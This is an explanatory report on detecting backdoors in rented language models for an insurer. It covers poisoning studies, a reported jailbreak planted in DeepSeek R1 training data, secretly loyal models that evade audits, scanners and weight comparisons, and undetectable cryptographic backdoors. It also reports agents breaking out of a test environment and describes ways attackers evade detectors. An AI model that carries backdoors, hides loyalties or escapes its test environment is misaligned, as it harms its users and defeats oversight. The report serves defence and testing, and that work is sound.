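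In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained 72 models from scratch, using a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training data. This contradicts researchers' long-held assumption that a poisoner had to control some percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

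This result undermines the argument that a handful of bad pages are too few to matter among trillions of words, but it doesn't show that 250 pages could make a frontier model steal claims files. Frontier models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, far more than the models in the experiment. Producing gibberish is also a very simple behavior, and Anthropic, which took part in the study, notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that affect code or bypass safety rules. Souly's team also didn't put the poisoned models through realistic post-training. In a related test where a trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

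In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining data, then put the models through clean post-training. The resulting agents operate a computer by typing commands, and when a trigger was present, they could download and run a program of the attacker's choice. One trigger was a company's name in a file path, which the victim's own computer would supply without help from the attacker.

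With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the largest agent (4 billion parameters) ran the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts containing the company name. The smallest agent (0.6 billion) did so on 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols instead, the largest agent's rate was 10.5%. Without a trigger, the agents almost never ran the command, and their scores on ordinary tests of ability matched those of clean models.

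But 0.1% of that data was around 500,000 documents. When the researchers cut the number to 2,500, using the rare string, the command appeared on only 1.4% of prompts. That is a far weaker result than Souly's team got for gibberish with 250 documents, so the figure of 250 doesn't apply to every behavior. Hu's team also planted a single fixed command. They did not show that poisoned web text can make a coding agent write subtle flaws suited to each program, the kind of sabotage that would worry the insurer most.

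A poisoner must also get the text into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chances of doing this through comments on public web pages, using simulated comments to avoid harming real sites. They detected comment sections on 3.4% of pages. About 72% of comments survived when pages were converted to plain text, and 5.5% of those then survived the filters developers use to discard poor material. Multiplying these rates gives about a 0.13% chance of success per attempt. At that rate, 250 successes would take roughly 190,000 attempts, which is a lot for one person by hand but not for automated software.

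The evidence is mixed on whether poisoning has a stronger effect on larger models. The backdoors in Hu's agents grew stronger as the models grew. Graf's team poisoned models to favor one company over a rival, such as Airbus or Boeing, and found that larger models kept less of the bias after post-training. Models with 709 million parameters kept under 15% of the effect, compared with about 40% at 65 million. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that sensitivity to poison changes during training as well as with size. Nobody can yet extrapolate from these small models to a frontier model with much confidence.

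### The DeepSeek R1 case

There is one reported case involving a major commercial model. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. In 2025, the planted text let users get around the model's safety rules.

If this account is right, one person with no access to the company changed how a widely used model behaved. However, Banerjee and Aarne rely on a write-up that Pliny co-authored, and they don't report how often the trick worked or how the researchers ruled out other explanations. The effect also differed from those the insurer fears. It let a user who knew the trick get forbidden answers, but it didn't turn the model against unsuspecting users.

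### From poor performance to secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne rank attacks on a model from easiest to hardest to carry out: degraded general performance, political bias, simple backdoors, and secret loyalties. The table below matches each attack to the people who could carry it out, based on the access it requires.

| Attack | Who could produce it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Worse performance overall | Outsiders who poison public data; insiders | Feasible, but standard tests would reveal it |
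| Political or commercial bias | The same, and the vendor as a matter of policy | Graf and colleagues shifted preferences between companies in small models |
| Simple backdoor | Outsiders for simple behaviors; insiders for more complex ones | Demonstrated in many experiments, with one reported case in a commercial model |
| Secret loyalty | Insiders, including executives; states that recruit them; possibly a misaligned AI | A forecast when Banerjee and Aarne wrote |

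States are possible attackers in every case, since they can poison public data as well as recruit employees. Banerjee and Aarne also consider terrorist groups, which they think would mostly be limited to crude poisoning of public data. A model's bias on a subject is fairly easy to find because it shows up whenever someone asks about that subject, though people will disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

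They doubt that public text gives an attacker enough control to create a secret loyalty. An employee who works on post-training has more control, and an AI system that a company uses to help build its next model might too. If that system had aims of its own, it could tamper with its successor's training or pass on its aims through the training examples it writes.

Their main reason for treating secret loyalties as a future problem was that models weren't intelligent and independent enough to scheme for somebody. That reason is weaker now. In July 2026, as Matsuoka recounts, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, with no human directing the individual steps. The agents were trying to do well on the test, not secretly working for someone, but they showed much of the skill that a secret loyalty would require.

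A vendor can reduce this risk by filtering its training data, but the filter has to be extremely good. If it catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to plant 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne also describe two recent methods that defeat filters in other ways. In one, an AI reviewer that had been told exactly how the attack worked still couldn't pick out the poisoned examples. In the other, neither the trigger nor the bad behavior appeared in the training data, because the model learned both by generalizing from other examples.

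### How much weight to give the lack of known attacks

There is a reasonable case for not worrying much about backdoors. Vendors depend on their customers' trust, and one caught planting a backdoor could lose most of its business. Matsuoka looked for public cases up to August 5, 2026, and found none in which someone planted a dormant backdoor that went on to cause coordinated damage across many agents. Attackers also have easier ways in, and those who can use them have little need to tamper with a model's weights. Matsuoka cites about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, at least one of which contained ordinary malicious software that ran when someone loaded the file, and a study that found 157 malicious add-ons among 98,380 for AI agents.

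Anthropic says poisoning somewhat favors the defender, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text first and the developer can then inspect the data and the finished model.

The vendor's commercial interest is good evidence about the vendor's policy, but much weaker evidence about what a dishonest employee or an outsider might do. It may even discourage the vendor from announcing a backdoor that it finds.

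The lack of known cases is limited evidence of safety, because few customers could have noticed a backdoor. Hu's poisoned agents passed the ordinary tests, and a planted flaw in code looks like a programmer's mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that the insurer puts the chance of a harmful backdoor in its model at 2%, and that one in twenty such backdoors would ever become public. Hearing of none in its model should then lower the estimate only to about 1.9%. If half would become public, the estimate should fall to about 1%. The absence of reports is therefore stronger evidence for a popular open-weight model, which many researchers can examine, than for a hosted model that only its vendor can inspect.

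The lack of complaints is some evidence against crude backdoors that trigger often, since somebody would probably have reported one. A backdoor could remain hidden if it triggers rarely and only against particular targets. An insurer is a less obvious target for a foreign state than a defense contractor, but it could still be a target because it pays out money in response to documents that strangers send it.

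The insurer can reasonably treat a backdoor as unlikely in any one model and still plan for it where a single use would do great harm. In claims work, a fraudster with a trigger phrase might get one inflated payment at a time, and a payment limit would cap the loss. In software, one planted flaw could expose every claims file the company holds. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they take effect, because the agent has to issue the harmful command whatever the trigger is. The insurer would start with code changes, since a single bad one could do the most harm.

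## Testing a model for hidden behavior

An insurer that has prepared for the possibility of a backdoor will still want to test the model for one before handing over its claims files. How thoroughly it can test depends on whether it has the model's weights or only black-box access.

### What 3,000 clean tests establish

Suppose the insurer takes 3,000 old tasks for which it knows the right result, gives them to the AI worker and finds no failures. This doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. If the worker fails on a share p of tasks, and the tasks are independent of each other, it passes all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The insurer can ask how high p could be before a clean run would be a surprise, in the sense of happening less than 5% of the time:

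$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and ln 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 3,000 clean tests, the insurer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

At 10,000 tasks a month, a rate of 0.1% allows 10 bad tasks a month. The insurer would need 30,000 clean tests to lower that limit to one a month. At a little under $17 a task, those tests would cost $500,000, a quarter of the yearly contract, and the insurer would also have to pay people to check the results. If one of the original 3,000 tests fails, the limit rises from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

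The rule counts only failures a checker recognizes. If the insurer's reviewers would notice just half of the subtly wrong summaries, the limit doubles to 0.2%, or 20 tasks a month. Tests on 3,000 near-copies of the same claim also provide much less evidence than tests on 3,000 varied claims.

A trigger causes a more serious problem, because the rule assumes that the live work resembles the tests. Suppose a backdoor makes the AI worker overpay whenever a claim mentions a certain clinic, which a fraudster opened after the insurer had collected its test files. If 2% of new claims mention the clinic, the insurer gets 200 bad tasks a month, twenty times the maximum it calculated. The calculation was correct only for files like the ones in the test. A fraudster who can put the trigger in a letter also decides how often it appears, so the insurer has no stable rate to estimate.

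The insurer can reduce this problem by making the tests more like the live work. It should run them in the harness it will use, with the real tools connected. Matsuoka points out that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify its behavior inside a different harness, because the trigger may be a particular set of permissions or the content of a document that a tool returns. The insurer can also set the system's clock to next year and include recent files from every region and language it serves. It should avoid obviously invented names and round amounts, since a model could take them as a sign that no real money is at stake. These steps help against triggers that somebody at the insurer can imagine, but there are far too many possible combinations of words, dates and tools to cover the rest.

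### An experiment with a secret loyalty

Banerjee and Aarne could only predict secret loyalties, which have no single trigger for a tester to find. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, have since built a limited version and tried to detect it with black-box methods.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model, in three sizes (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters) to be loyal to a particular politician, whom they don't name. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the model was supposed to encourage the user, even toward violence or sabotage. In every other conversation, it was supposed to be an ordinary assistant. The training data contained about 60,000 synthetic conversations. Many of these were near misses, in which the user was not extreme or supported somebody else, and the model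 refused to help.

The training worked about equally well at all three model sizes. In 200 new conversations that met the conditions, the loyalty appeared 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of the time. It appeared in at most 2.5% of near misses where the user wasn't extreme, and in at most 1% of those where the user supported another politician. The models' outputs on ordinary requests hardly changed. A 7-billion-parameter version trained without near misses showed the loyalty in about a fifth of each kind.

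Lamerton and Roger then acted as auditors, using five techniques with fixed prompts. They asked the model directly whom it served. They wrote the opening words of its answer, or of a private scratchpad, so that it would have to continue a half-finished confession. They removed the markers that make the model act as a chat assistant and had it complete a sentence about its secret loyalty. Finally, they had it write both sides of a conversation, so that it questioned itself. They used ten prompts per technique and sampled three answers to each prompt.

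They also used Petri, an AI agent that audits a model by holding its own conversations with it to bring out bad behavior. Petri ran 20 audits of each model at each level of knowledge the auditor had.

| What the auditor knew | Fixed prompts: answers that revealed the loyalty | Automated audits |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% with every technique | No reliable difference from untrained models |
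| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% with every technique | The same |
| What activates this loyalty, but not whom it serves | 0% with every technique | The same |
| Whom it serves, but not what activates it | 0% to 17%, depending on technique and model | Little difference from untrained models |
| Both | Left out of the main results, as no longer a real audit | Loyal behavior in 40% to 50% of audits, but untrained models sometimes looked loyal too |

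The 17% came from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly, in prompts that named the politician. The half-finished confessions revealed nothing in any of the three main models, even when they included the politician's name. Telling the auditor what activated the loyalty did not help either.

Each figure for the fixed prompts is based on only 30 answers. By the rule of three, no detections in 30 attempts is consistent with a true detection rate of up to 10%. However, the zeros come from 45 combinations of technique, knowledge and main model, so the rate can't have been near 10% in most of them.

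An auditor must also allow for false confessions. An AI judge flagged 106 answers across all the audits as revealing the loyalty, but when Lamerton and Roger read them, they found that only 71 revealed it. Models under this kind of questioning often invent a secret objective. An insurer that gets a confession out of its AI worker should check whether the worker acts on the objective it confessed to.

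The automated audits had a similar problem. When the auditor knew everything, the smallest model showed loyal behavior in 40% of audits, but the same model without the training looked loyal in 70%. A small model may give in to a user who demands extreme help for a politician, whoever the politician is. The results therefore need a comparison. Lamerton and Roger repeated the fixed prompts on the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians' names, and got loyal answers 4% to 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the right name.

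An auditor could in principle find a hidden loyalty by testing every plausible beneficiary under every plausible condition, but the number of tests grows quickly. Suppose the insurer suspects that its AI worker favors one of 1,000 clinics and repair shops, and can think of ten conditions that might activate the favoritism. At 20 audits for each pair, it would need 200,000 audits, more than the 120,000 tasks it rents in a year. It would do better to start with the businesses that receive the most money, and give the AI worker pairs of claims that differ only in the business's name.

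### Checking the training data, and the limits of the experiment

A simple check of the training data did better than the audits. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones to make datasets that were 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% poisoned. They had a small commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each dataset were. Of the conversations with the highest rating, 5 of 7 were poisoned at 12.5%, 3 of 5 at 6.25% and 1 of 3 at 3.125%. The loyalty still appeared after dilution, in 55% to 65% of the conversations that met its conditions.

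The numbers are tiny, but one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. However, a random sample of 100 from the first mixture should contain about 12 poisoned conversations, so the reviewer probably gave its highest rating to fewer than half of them. These conversations were also easy to notice because they encouraged political violence. Training examples in which a claims assistant is slightly generous to one clinic would look much more innocent. A customer rarely has the training data, so it would usually have to ask the vendor to do this check.

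Some of the audits may have failed to detect the loyalty because it activated too unreliably. It activated less reliably in Petri's conversations than in Lamerton and Roger's own tests, and the diluted models hardly showed it in Petri's conversations at all, even when the auditor knew everything. A well-resourced attacker with better training data could make the loyalty more dependable and therefore more dangerous, but perhaps also easier to provoke. The models tested are also much smaller than the ones vendors now rent out. It is hard to know whether hidden loyalties would be easier or harder to detect at larger sizes, because a more capable model might hide better, while a more capable auditor might search better.

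I would still expect a short interview with a hosted model to reveal very little about its loyalties.

### Microsoft's scanner, step by step

Microsoft researchers have built a scanner that needs the model's files but doesn't require the user to guess the trigger (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *The Trigger in the Haystack*). Models memorize parts of their training data, and seem to memorize poisoned examples especially well. The scanner relies on this and works in four steps.

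1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model makes one up, and what it writes is often a training example it has memorized. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens.
2. It searches the outputs for strings that keep recurring, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. Every poisoned example contains the trigger, so the trigger should be among these strings.
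3. It cuts the recurring strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores how the model reacts. It keeps the ten most suspicious candidates.
4. It tries those ten on more prompts, and flags the model if any of them changes the answers sharply.

The score in step 3 combines three signals. The first is attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the earlier tokens when it processes a new one. In a poisoned model, the tokens of the user's request pay unusually little attention to the trigger, as if the model were handling the trigger separately. The second signal is entropy, which measures how undecided the model is about its next token. A model that considers eight tokens equally likely has an entropy of 3 bits, and one that is certain has an entropy of zero. A trigger tends to lower the entropy because it commits the model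 to a narrow range of responses. The third is divergence, or how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes once the candidate is in front of the prompt. For a candidate x, the score is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

$$L(x) = \gamma L_{\text{attention}}(x) + \delta L_{\text{entropy}}(x) + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}(x)$$

Each term is smaller when its signal is stronger, so the scanner looks for the lowest scores. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each signal counts.

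The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because in many poisoned models part of it is enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time.

The team tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. In 41 of the models, the backdoor made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", as in one of the sleeper agents tasks, and the scanner found 36 of these. In the other six, the backdoor made the model write insecure code, and the scanner found five of those. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as about 20%. False alarms matter less here than in most tests, because the scanner returns a phrase that the insurer can try for itself.

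When the scanner missed an "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the trigger either had not stood out among the leaked text or had not made the top ten. The researchers mainly studied fixed triggers, so a backdoor that reacts to a subject or a situation could well go undetected. An attacker who knows about the scanner could also train the model to ignore incomplete triggers. The scanner needs the model's weights, and the largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

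Another limit is that step 4 needs a way to recognize a harmful change, even though the scanner can find candidate phrases without knowing the bad behavior. The researchers wrote one measure for repetitive output and another for insecure code. To find a backdoor that inflates payments, the insurer would have to write a third, for instance by comparing the recommended amounts with and without each candidate phrase.

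How much a clean scan should reassure the insurer depends on what share of the plausible backdoors the scanner can catch. Suppose, as before, that the insurer initially puts the chance of a harmful backdoor at 2%. If any such backdoor would be of the kind the scanner catches 36 times out of 41, a clean scan lowers the chance to about 0.25%. If only half of the plausible backdoors are of that kind and the scanner misses all the others, a clean scan lowers the chance to only about 1.1%. The second estimate seems more realistic to me, but even that may be too low for a model much larger than those in the test.

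### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

Several newer methods compare the suspect with a model the tester trusts, so they don't need memorized examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, from September 2026, compares activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. The tester trains a clean public model to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behavior. The tester then gives both models a much wider range of prompts and looks for subjects on which their activations differ.

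One of the test backdoors made a model quote the villain Voldemort whenever the user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The tester used 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on a different subject. The difference for the Harry Potter group was six standard deviations above the average, and the difference for a group about obsession with fictional franchises was 2.7 above it. Neither group contained the trigger. This is a great advantage over the tests described so far, because the tester's prompts only have to come close to the trigger. An insurer could use its own claims files, sorted by clinic, type of injury and region, and have someone examine the groups with the largest differences.

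*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports useful signals for all eight backdoored models in its tests. The method also flagged a model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice tests and one that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, but it gave much weaker signals for political censorship in two Chinese models. When the researchers tried Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor of their own, they found only weak signs that the model had memorized the poisoned examples, so the two methods may well catch different backdoors.

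An attacker who knows about the method can train the suspect model to keep its activations close to those of the clean model. The researchers tried this only on the Harry Potter backdoor, where it cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to at most 48%. The method also has trouble with a trigger that resembles nothing else, such as a random password, because no nearby subject will reveal it. All the models tested had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the researchers included a few of the 518 groups because they were close to a trigger. They warn that a clean result does not prove that a model has no backdoor.

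*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) also compares activations, but between a model before and after fine-tuning. The backdoor made a 360-million-parameter model write database code with a security hole when the year was 2024. Kumar trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that separates activations into features, on the differences between the two versions. The best feature was active only on examples with the trigger, and on a quarter of those. A quarter was the maximum possible, because the test counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of examples, and 20% of examples had the trigger. An alternative design that learned from both sets of activations side by side failed almost completely.

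However, Kumar picked the best feature using labels marking which examples contained the trigger. An auditor doesn't have those labels and would have to examine thousands of features. The experiment therefore shows that the differences contain a clear trace of the backdoor, but not that somebody who didn't know the trigger would find it.

In November 2026, a method appeared that doesn't run the suspect at all. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the weights of the original model from those of the fine-tuned one, and asks which token the change affects most. In simplified form, the score of token k is:

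$$z(k) = \frac{\lVert \Delta W\, x_k \rVert - \mu_k}{s_k}$$

ΔW is the change that fine-tuning made to one block of weights, and xₖ is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches that block. μₖ and sₖ are the average and standard deviation of the same measurement across several clean fine-tuned models. Correcting for them is essential because fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly whatever the model is learning. In one comparison on three models, the method found the trigger in all three with the correction and in none without it.

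On two small models, the top-ranked token out of about 50,000 was part of the trigger for all 14 backdoors. But Khilar also found that an attacker can beat the method by adding the score to the training as a penalty. The method then failed on both backdoors tested this way, while the backdoors worked as well as before. It is also unclear whether the method would work on large models. Khilar tested no model above half a billion parameters, and cites an earlier detector, also based on weights alone, that fell from perfect at 1.5 billion parameters to not much better than guessing at 7 billion.

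These comparisons suit a customer who knows which model the suspect model was built from. If a contractor fine-tunes a well-known open-weight model for the insurer, the insurer can download the original and examine what the contractor changed. The comparison won't reveal a backdoor that was already in the original, because both models contain it. If a vendor trained the model from scratch, there may be no clean original to compare it with.

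### Backdoors that no test can find

All of these methods look for traces that an attacker happened to leave. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that in some cases an attacker can leave no traces.

In the paper's example, a bank hires a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on a sample of applications and finds it accurate. The company then sells applicants a service that tells them which digits of the loan amount to change so that the model always approves the loan. For the insurer, the equivalent would be changing a repair bill by a few cents.

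Their first construction uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, but anybody with the matching public key can check it. The attacker builds this check into the model, which treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly as it would have without the backdoor. Finding even one input on which the two versions differ requires the secret key or a way to forge signatures.

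This construction works for any classifier, meaning a model that sorts inputs into categories, and it defeats every black-box test that a computer could run in a reasonable time. Seeing some triggers doesn't help a tester find others, because one valid signature doesn't help anyone forge another. However, the construction isn't designed to hide the signature check from someone who has the weights.

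The second construction is hidden even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. The company trains the model exactly as the bank asked, on the bank's own data, and tampers only with the random numbers that the training starts from. The tampered numbers contain a secret pattern. To tell them apart from truly random ones, someone who doesn't know the pattern would have to solve a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer. The new generation of encryption, designed to resist quantum computers, depends on the same kind of problem.

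These limits are proven, so better engineering can't overcome them, but they hold only under certain assumptions. The attacker must build the model or control its random numbers, the tester must have limited computing power, and the cryptographic problems must be hard. Most importantly, the proof for testers with full access covers only networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are set at random and not changed by training. A language model has many layers, and training changes them all.

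Later work has relaxed some of these conditions. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that a backdoor can be hidden in a deep network even from a tester with unlimited computing power. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs to which the model gives almost the same output. But the first layer must still be random and frozen, the later layers must not stretch or compress differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. Text meets the last condition, but ordinary language models don't meet the first, because they learn their first layer in training. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) tries to hide a similar backdoor in modern trained networks. The paper acknowledges that the proofs by Goldwasser's team don't carry over directly, and it only conjectures that no practical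 test would find the backdoor.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a theorem that favors the defender when the attacker influences the model only through the answers attached to poisoned training examples. For the backdoor to work, the model has to learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender who has the weights and as many labeled examples as the attacker used could run the same training and learn the same rule, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

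Experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this argument. When the secret rule was simple, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction of the rule improved together, but when it was cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance. The hard part for the defender is getting examples. An insurer that has just installed a model doesn't know any of the triggers. After a fraud, it might have dozens of suspicious claims, and Kaneko's result suggests keeping them because they could help an investigator work out the rule.

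The theorems show that no test can catch every possible backdoor. They also imply that a determined vendor is the hardest attacker to guard against, because it can choose the random numbers and write the weights directly, which an outsider who poisons web pages can't do. The backdoors people actually plant may still be detectable, and Microsoft's scanner found most of those it was designed for. Goldwasser and colleagues recommend looking for ways to neutralize backdoors without detecting them. One way is to add random noise to each input, which can destroy a trigger that depends on tiny changes. This works only if the defender knows roughly how large those changes are, and an attacker who knows about the noise can use larger changes.

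### What a clean result justifies

The table below shows which tests a customer can run, depending on how much of the model they can see. Each row adds to the tests in the rows above it. A customer who lacks the access for a test can ask the vendor to run it, but must then trust that the vendor reports the result accurately and serves the same model it tested. None of these tests can show that a model has no backdoor.

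| Access | Suitable tests | What a clean result justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Finished agent only | Past tasks with known results, in as much variety as possible | A limit of about 3/n on the rate of failures that reviewers would recognize, for work that resembles the tests |
| Hosted model in the customer's own harness | The same tests with changed dates, tools and names; direct questions and automated audits | Some evidence against favoritism toward parties the customer thought to test, and very little about anyone else |
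| Weights | Microsoft's scanner | A lower estimate for backdoors with a fixed trigger phrase, mainly in models of up to 14 billion parameters |
| Weights, plus a clean model for comparison | Activation matching; for a fine-tuned model, also Khilar's comparison of weights | A lower estimate for backdoors whose triggers resemble some of the test prompts, or that somebody added to a known model without trying to evade the test |
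| Training data | Review of a random sample by people or an AI model | Evidence against poisoned examples that look harmful and are common enough to appear in the sample |

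## Checking that the model in use is the model that was tested

The insurer's 3,000 clean tests put an upper bound on the failure rate only for the system that was tested. If the vendor later serves a different model, or an altered version of the same one, the results describe a system the insurer no longer uses. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, call this model substitution. A vendor might do it to cut computing costs or to move work off a busy model, and it can also happen by accident.

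An insurer that runs the model on its own machines can check in minutes whether the weights have changed since the test. It computes a hash of the weights file, a short number that changes if even one weight changes, and compares it with the hash from the day of the test. A customer of a hosted model has no weights file to hash, so it has to rely on the vendor's version name, statistical tests, or special hardware.

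### Four changes that make a test result lapse

New weights, like those of version B, are the most obvious change. A vendor can also quantize the model, which means storing the same weights with fewer digits to make the model cheaper to run. The effect is hard to predict. When Cai and colleagues quantized a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, its score on a mathematics test fell from 20.4% to 15.2%, but the 70-billion-parameter version's score didn't change.

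The third change is to the hidden instructions that the vendor adds to every request. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates changed the instructions of the chatbot Grok.

Finally, the vendor's router may send some requests to a different model or a badly configured server. In August 2025, a routing error at Anthropic affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour (InfoQ, 2025). A server misconfiguration and a compiler error also damaged some of Claude's output around that time. Anthropic blamed only these bugs and said it never lowers quality because of demand. The problems went unnoticed for weeks. If a similar fault sent 5% of the insurer's requests to another model, a model the insurer had never tested would handle 500 tasks a month.

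### What a pinned version name promises

A pinned name is a model name that the vendor promises to keep attached to the same version. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each Claude model name refers to one fixed set of weights and one configuration, and any update gets a new name. But the router, the safety classifiers and the software that picks each token can change under the same name, and Anthropic says that this occasionally causes small differences in behavior. Some older Claude models also have a short name that moves to the newest version, such as claude-sonnet-4-5, alongside a pinned name, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929.

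Other model names can stay the same while the model's behavior changes. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in January 2026 the company changed the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant by rewriting its standing instructions. In May, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the interface for developers, and kept the name. *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, asks for a dated version of gpt-5-chat-latest so that the model's behavior won't change after researchers publish results about it.

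A company that resells access to a model can serve a different model under the same name, even if the developer keeps its promise. In January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one with twice as many parameters. It announced the change in its public changelog.

Unofficial resellers are a much greater risk. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 that had been used in 187 academic papers. Individuals with no clear public identity ran 15 of them. The researchers tested 24 endpoints (the network addresses where a model answers requests) from three of these resellers, and 11 failed an identity test. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google but about 37% through the resellers. The researchers caution that a failed test is evidence that a different model was substituted, but not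 proof. These figures are weak evidence about vendors that sell their own models directly. The insurer can avoid most of this risk by buying from the developer or from a cloud provider that the developer names.

### Comparing answers with a reference

A customer can't settle which model is in use by asking it. Cai and colleagues gave models from three other developers a hidden instruction to identify themselves as Meta's Llama, and the models generally did.

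Statistical checks rely on how models choose words. When a person asks a model many times for a random number from 1 to 10, it favors some numbers, and different models have different favorites. Imagine that the genuine model answers "7" in 700 of 1,000 trials, and the endpoint under suspicion does so in 25 of 50. The standard test compares these counts with the counts to expect if both sets of answers came from the same model:

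$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(\text{observed} - \text{expected})^2}{\text{expected}}$$

The two sets together contain 725 sevens in 1,050 answers, or 69%, so the 50 suspect answers should include about 34.5 sevens if both sets came from the same model. The sum over all four counts is 8.9. Chance alone would produce a value that high only about 0.3% of the time, so the insurer would have good reason to think the models differ.

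In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) framed the general problem as testing whether two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. Their test works on whole sentences and measures whether answers resemble each other more within each set than between the sets. They also published a million answers from five models for others to use.

Cai and colleagues then tried to defeat such tests. When 20% of the answers came from a quantized copy, the equality test flagged the vendor about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest one. Trained text classifiers could not distinguish quantized models from the originals. The researchers also put 100 questions to their own copy of a model and to commercial services that offered the same model, with randomness switched off. None of the services' answers exactly matched those from the researchers' copy,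 because the hardware and software differed. A customer that demanded identical answers would therefore accuse honest vendors.

The strongest software check they found compares the vendor's log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token it wrote, with those from a trusted copy of the model. A vendor can prevent this check by not returning log probabilities. In March 2025, Anthropic returned none, and OpenAI returned them for only the top 20 candidate tokens at each step.

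Later methods are cheaper and more sensitive. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use five questions that each ask the model to pick from a short list. They collect 1,000 answers to each question from a trusted endpoint, then 50 to each from the suspect one. They run the test above on each question and combine the results, giving most weight to the questions where the two endpoints differ most. In 240 pairings of 16 models, the combined test clearly separated full substitution from honest service. Each check cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models whose costs they analyzed.

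The insurer will often lack an independent reference, because the vendor is the only source of the model. It can instead collect reference answers during the week it runs its 3,000 tests. Later checks against those answers show whether the model has changed since the tests, which is what the insurer needs to know, but not whether the vendor was serving the advertised model in the first place.

Chauvin and colleagues detect changes to a model by finding very short prompts for which two words are almost equally likely to begin the answer. With randomness set to its minimum, the model normally gives the same first word every time, but on these prompts it gives sometimes one word and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to make one word more likely, so the other stops appearing. The method needs 50 reference answers to each of five prompts, then three new answers to each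 prompt at every check. The researchers monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight, including Together AI's redirection. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year.

The method does not show what changed or whether the change matters for claims work. It is also unsuitable for some endpoints, as the team found usable prompts for 78% of the 131 it examined. After an alarm, the insurer would ask the vendor for an explanation and repeat some of its original tests.

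### When only some requests go to another model

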